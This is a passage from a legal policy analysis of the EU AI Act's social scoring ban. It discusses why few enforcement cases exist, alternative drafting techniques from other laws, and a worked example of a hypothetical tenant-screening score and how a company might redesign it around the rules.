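In one group of incidents, authorities used an algorithm to flag people on housing benefit for fraud, which led to needless investigations and violations of their rights. The Commission classed these incidents as likely high-risk uses and did not discuss whether the social scoring ban might apply. Yet under its own Guidelines, a fraud score for household allowances is banned if it relies on data such as a spouse's nationality. The incident summaries may not have specified what data the algorithm used, in which case nobody could have told whether the system was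 banned or high-risk. A market surveillance authority that sorted complaints by subject, without asking about data, could miss a banned system in the same way.

The review concluded that there was too little experience to judge how well the bans worked, but that a better assessment should be possible once they had applied for at least a year. The bans had applied for more than 15 months when the Commission published the review, but the incidents it analysed dated from May 2025 or earlier, and the consultation had closed in July 2025. The review's conclusions singled out only one possible gap in the bans, which concerned AI-generated sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The next review was due in 2026.

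### What the lack of cases can mean

Four months of full supervision is too short to complete most cases. The Italian data protection authority stopped Mevaluate's reputation ratings about 17 months after the group first presented them, and its Dutch counterpart fined the tax authority more than two years after the FSV blacklist was switched off. An authority that opened a social scoring case on the first day of supervision would probably still be reviewing the scorer's documents.

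Some enforcement may also happen in private. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a company before any formal step. So far these have involved makers of general-purpose models. If the office treats scoring systems similarly, a platform could change its score after a few meetings and the public might never hear about it.

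Scorers may have changed their systems without any contact with a regulator. If a lawyer persuades an insurer not to buy bank records, there is no public record of it, and the possible fines are large enough that insurers would take such advice seriously. Deterrence is a less convincing explanation for public bodies, which some states may choose not to fine at all. There is little direct evidence of deterrence. Sweden dropped its benefit fraud profile in the year the ban began to apply, but the data protection investigation is a more likely reason.

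There is better evidence that detection is weak. Many states were late in naming an authority, and people rarely know that a system has scored them. Journalists, campaigners or unions exposed most of the scoring systems that caused scandals. People who discover a suspicious score today will probably take it to an organisation they have heard of, which is unlikely to be their country's market surveillance authority.

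The ban's wording probably also explains part of the lack of enforcement cases. Deliveroo and Foodinho used fixed formulas, and FSV was a list, so they might not have counted as AI. The Dutch childcare benefit model and Rotterdam's welfare model are closer to the Commission's examples of banned systems, but both had ended before 2025. Cnaf's score is one of the most controversial known systems still running, and most of its variables are relevant to the benefits it checks. These cases are weak evidence about systems that nobody has exposed.

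Claimants, like the couriers' unions, may also gain more from other laws. The groups suing Cnaf rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, partly because the decision they challenge dates from 2024. Courts have years of GDPR judgments to follow. If the choice of law is the main reason for the lack of cases under the ban, people may have more protection than the ban's record suggests, at least where a score depends on unlawfully reused data.

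If the wording of the ban is the obstacle, inspectors will examine AI scoring systems over the next few years and find that they fall outside it. If the obstacle is detection or the choice of law, data protection authorities will keep describing AI scores built on unrelated data while market surveillance authorities bring no cases. Telling these explanations apart requires authorities to publish inspections that find no breach, including what kind of system they examined and what data it used.

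## Other ways to draw the line

If inspectors keep finding harmful scores that the ban on social scoring does not cover, legislators may have to reword it. They could borrow techniques already used in other laws. Each technique blocks some ways of evading a rule but not others.

### Forbidding an effect or a kind of data

A legislature can forbid an effect regardless of its purpose, as the AI Act does in its separate ban on manipulative AI. The 2021 draft covered only systems intended to distort people's behaviour, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that few vendors would admit to that intention. Sellers were already disguising stalkerware, software for spying on a partner, as a way to keep track of children. The final text covers manipulative techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour in a harmful way, so a company can breach it without intending to,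 as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains.

A scoring ban could forbid any rating that shuts people out of housing, work or essential services. It could cover fixed formulas, like the one Deliveroo used to rank its couriers, so that a platform could not escape the ban by avoiding AI. But a bank that turns down a loan applicant with no income also shuts her out, so the ban would need a test of whether a refusal was justified. That test would resemble the existing proportionality test and leave scorers with the same uncertainty.

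Bans by effect can also miss harm that builds up gradually, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted about the draft ban on manipulation. Someone who pays a slightly higher deposit, phone tariff and insurance premium because of three different scores may never suffer a single loss large enough to fall under the ban.

A list of forbidden data is much easier to apply. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, forbids advertisers to target online political ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as religion or health. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, advertisers may use other personal data only if they collected them from the person with her explicit consent. The Consumer Credit Directive and the Platform Work Directive also list forbidden data. An inspector only has to check what data a system uses, so a scorer gains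 nothing by renaming the score or arguing that the data are relevant. But the scorer can look for substitutes, such as surnames or postcodes in place of religion.

Such a list can also make scores less accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people applying for flats will stop paying their rent. An agency that uses every kind of data catches 30 of them by refusing 100 people. If it may not use social media posts, it has to refuse 120 people to catch the same 30. The landlords' losses stay the same, but another 20 reliable tenants are refused. The list benefits people who want to post freely but leaves those 20 worse off.

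### Restricting uses and recipients

Lawmakers can also list the permitted uses and forbid the rest. The AI Act allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for listed objectives, such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. The Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly limits the supply of credit reports. A seller with a new use must then persuade the legislature before selling, rather than start selling and wait for a regulator to object.

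The technique fails if the list contains a vague entry. The American list includes a "legitimate business need" connected with a transaction that the consumer started, which could describe many things. But a strict list also blocks useful ideas. An energy supplier that wanted to use credit data to find customers entitled to a cheaper tariff might have to wait years for an amendment.

A rule can instead limit who receives a score. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 US financial privacy law, generally bars a company that receives customer data from a bank from passing the data to an outsider, unless the bank could lawfully have done so itself. The settlements that bar General Motors from giving driving data to consumer reporting agencies work in much the same way, but only for five years.

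A bar like this would stop someone's score from passing from her bank to her landlord and then to her employer. A company could get around it by buying the scorer, as Airbnb bought Trooly, or by asking applicants to obtain and submit their own scores. A complete bar would also stop marketplaces from warning each other about stolen cards. Credit agencies exist to share records, so they would need an exemption, and other sellers of scores would ask for one too.

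### Circumvention clauses and registers

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, broadly prohibits circumvention. Companies may not split up their services to stay below the Act's size thresholds, and platforms it covers may not undermine its rules by contractual, technical or any other means. The ban on social scoring has no such clause, but under the Guidelines, authorities should interpret the words "over a certain period of time" in a way that avoids circumvention.

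An anti-evasion clause would let an authority act against an agency that divided one score among three subsidiaries. It would help less against a scorer that replaced its trained model with a fixed table of points, since that scorer has arguably complied with a law about AI by no longer using it. If a court called this evasion, companies that simplified their systems in good faith would also be at risk.

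A register can help regulators find scores. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, providers will have to enter most systems listed in Annex III in an EU database, describe their intended purpose and keep the entry up to date. Public authorities will also have to register their use of such systems. A company that registered a score for lenders and later marketed it to employers would have to amend its entry.

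Registration would make some reuse of data easier to notice, though it would not forbid any. It might have alerted drivers to General Motors' sales of driving data years before a newspaper did, if someone had read the entry. It would probably have done little about FSV, the Dutch fraud blacklist, which officials kept running even after finding that it broke the GDPR. Each score would require only modest paperwork. The larger problem is that thousands of routine entries could make a harmful one hard to find.

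### Proposals from scholars, campaigners and companies

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested replacing harm tests with "flexible red lines" based on what a reasonable person would accept. They modeled this on Canada's federal privacy law for companies, which lets companies use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The Canadian regulator treats some uses as "no-go zones", including profiling that leads to unfair, unethical or discriminatory treatment contrary to human rights law.

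The two scholars were discussing manipulation, but the Canadian rule could also apply to scoring, with or without AI, and nobody has to prove a particular injury. However, a company can learn little from the rule about a practice that the regulator has not yet considered.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that policymakers should rely less on rules built around a single system. They think the AI Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each participant has a clearly defined role. They call for closer monitoring by public institutions, because occasional checks do not equip regulators to intervene. They are writing about AI agents, which pursue goals with little human supervision, and they consider the Act's approach arguably suitable for conventional AI. A score is conventional AI, but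 its risks can also change when a new kind of buyer starts using it.

In the European Commission's 2025 consultation, about 20% of respondents suggested changes to the high-risk list, roughly twice the share that proposed new bans. According to the Commission's review, some pointed out that the list does not clearly cover tenant screening. Others wanted to add debt-collection AI, which energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use. The review does not separate companies' suggestions from campaigners'. Campaigners have asked for more elsewhere, as American consumer groups did in 2007 over insurers' use of credit data.

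Companies have mostly asked for fewer absolute rules and more clarity. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that members of the Commission's expert group on AI said industry pressure led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. Two thirds of the group represented industry. Evans and Nance, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, welcomed the Guidelines for giving much-needed clarity but noted that some questions remained open.

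### One tenant score, from the first data to the housing office

Suppose a company sells landlords a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely an applicant is to pay the rent. It trains a model on past tenants' rent payments over two years, their customer ratings if they worked as couriers for a delivery app, and their public social media posts. Most landlords reject anyone who scores below 70. One applicant has never paid her rent late and would score 90 on that alone, but her courier average of 4.1 stars and her posts complaining about a former landlord lower her score to 64.

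**Collecting the data.** The GDPR applies before anyone is scored. Her former landlord recorded her payments to manage the tenancy, and the delivery app collected her ratings to run its service, so neither can simply pass the data on for a new purpose. The company could ask her to get the ratings herself, since the Platform Work Directive lets couriers take their ratings with them. But if she has to hand them over to get a flat, it is doubtful that she has freely consented.

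**Offering the score to landlords.** The EU's social scoring ban applies as soon as the company puts the system on the market, even if no landlord has rejected anyone yet. According to the law firm Freshfields, online access is enough, so the company does not have to deliver any software. If the company runs the system itself and sells only the scores, the ban still covers it as a user. Evans and Nance think the ban also covers a reseller that markets the system under someone else's brand.

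The system meets the conditions for being banned. The trained model is AI, it evaluates people on two years of behaviour, and a rejection is unfavourable treatment. Rent payments pass the context test because they come from renting, but the courier ratings and posts fail it and account for the whole 26-point drop. The company would also have trouble with the proportionality test, since complaining about a landlord is no reason to deny someone a home. Unlike a lender, the company has no EU law that lists the data it may use.

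In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would also apply at this stage, because landlords use the score to decide who gets a flat. The company would have to follow the Act's rules on accuracy and disputes, but it could keep using all three sources.

**A lawful version.** If the company removed the courier ratings and the posts, the system could still be high-risk. High-risk systems in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include credit scores that an agency shares with others to decide who gets housing. The Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what a contract requires, which covers a prediction of unpaid rent but not a prediction that someone will be noisy. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) notes that a system does not become high-risk merely because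 it affects an essential service, so a "good neighbour" score could decide who gets a flat without being high-risk.

**Rejecting applicants.** Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a tenant score if landlords follow it closely enough for the Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case to cover the score. The company that produces the score may then owe the applicant an explanation, even if a letting agent signs each rejection.

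**Selling to a housing office.** Two years later, a city housing office buys the original score to rank people waiting for social housing. The Texas ban and the 2021 draft of the EU ban could apply only at this point, because a public body is now using the score. In Texas, someone would also have to show that the office intended to calculate a social score.

Even a version based only on rent payments is harder to justify here than in the private market, because late payments may show that someone needs a cheaper home. Under the Guidelines, giving some people lower priority for housing can count as unfavourable treatment. A system that passes both tests is still high-risk under the Commission's draft, which includes systems that rank applicants for social housing. The company has openly found a new market, so this is not quite function creep in Koops's sense, but a tenant whose payment records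 went to private landlords may not have expected a housing office to use them.

The company could respond by changing the product in several ways.

| Redesign | What it could escape | What could still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with fixed points | The EU ban and the high-risk duties | GDPR, or a ban by effect that is not limited to AI |
| Use only rent payments | The context test, when private landlords buy the score | The proportionality test and the high-risk duties |
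| Sell it as a check for forged payslips | The high-risk entry on credit scores | The EU ban |
| Replace posts with the hour of application | A list that forbids only social media data | The context test |
| Refuse to sell to public bodies | The Texas ban and the high-risk entry on public benefits | The EU ban and the high-risk entry on credit scores |
| Have staff review each rejection | Possibly Article 22 of the GDPR | The EU ban |

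Renaming the product has limited effect. The Commission's draft leaves a fraud tool outside the credit entry only if detecting fraud is its main intended use. A company that sold the product to predict unpaid rent could not meet this condition by adding a payslip check. But a genuine fraud tool would remain outside the entry even if its results later fed into a credit assessment. The company could therefore try to move the analysis of posts into a separate product that looks for false identities and supply the results to its scoring system. An inspector could defeat this arrangement by treating the two products as one.

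Replacing the model with fixed points would be the most effective way to avoid the ban. Staff could award 60 points for a clean rent record, 20 for a courier rating above 4.5 and 20 for having no disputes with landlords online. The applicant would get 60 points and miss the cut-off of 70. This version is a clear functional equivalent, since it uses the same data and rejects the same woman but contains no AI. It might predict unpaid rent less accurately than the model did, so the change could leave landlords worse off without helping applicants.

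### Who gains from narrow rules and from broad standards

A clear rule such as "do not use social media" helps a landlord with two flats, who can follow it without a lawyer, and an inspector with a small budget. It also helps an applicant who was refused a flat because of her posts, since she only has to show that the landlord used them. But it also helps a company looking for a way round it, because the company knows exactly where the rule stops.

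When the Commission published its Guidelines, an official said they aimed to give legal certainty to providers, deployers and market surveillance authorities, but he did not list the people being scored (BusinessWorld, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*).

Broad standards help people whose scores harm them in ways no legislator foresaw, but only if somebody brings a case. The litigation over Mevaluate, the Italian reputation rating, took nearly seven years from the regulator's ban to the final ruling. Few rejected tenants could keep a case going that long. Large companies cope better with vague rules because they can pay for advice and defend a doubtful score in court, while a cautious small firm may abandon a lawful one.

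The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write and broad standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth the effort for situations that recur often. Renting is such a situation, because landlords choose tenants every day and have much the same reasons to want information about them. An EU list of the data landlords may use, covering paper forms as well as AI, would stop both the original tenant score and the version with fixed points. The broad ban could remain in place for AI scores that nobody has thought of yet. Lenders already work under this combination, since the Consumer Credit Directive specifies the data they may use and the AI Act's ban also applies.
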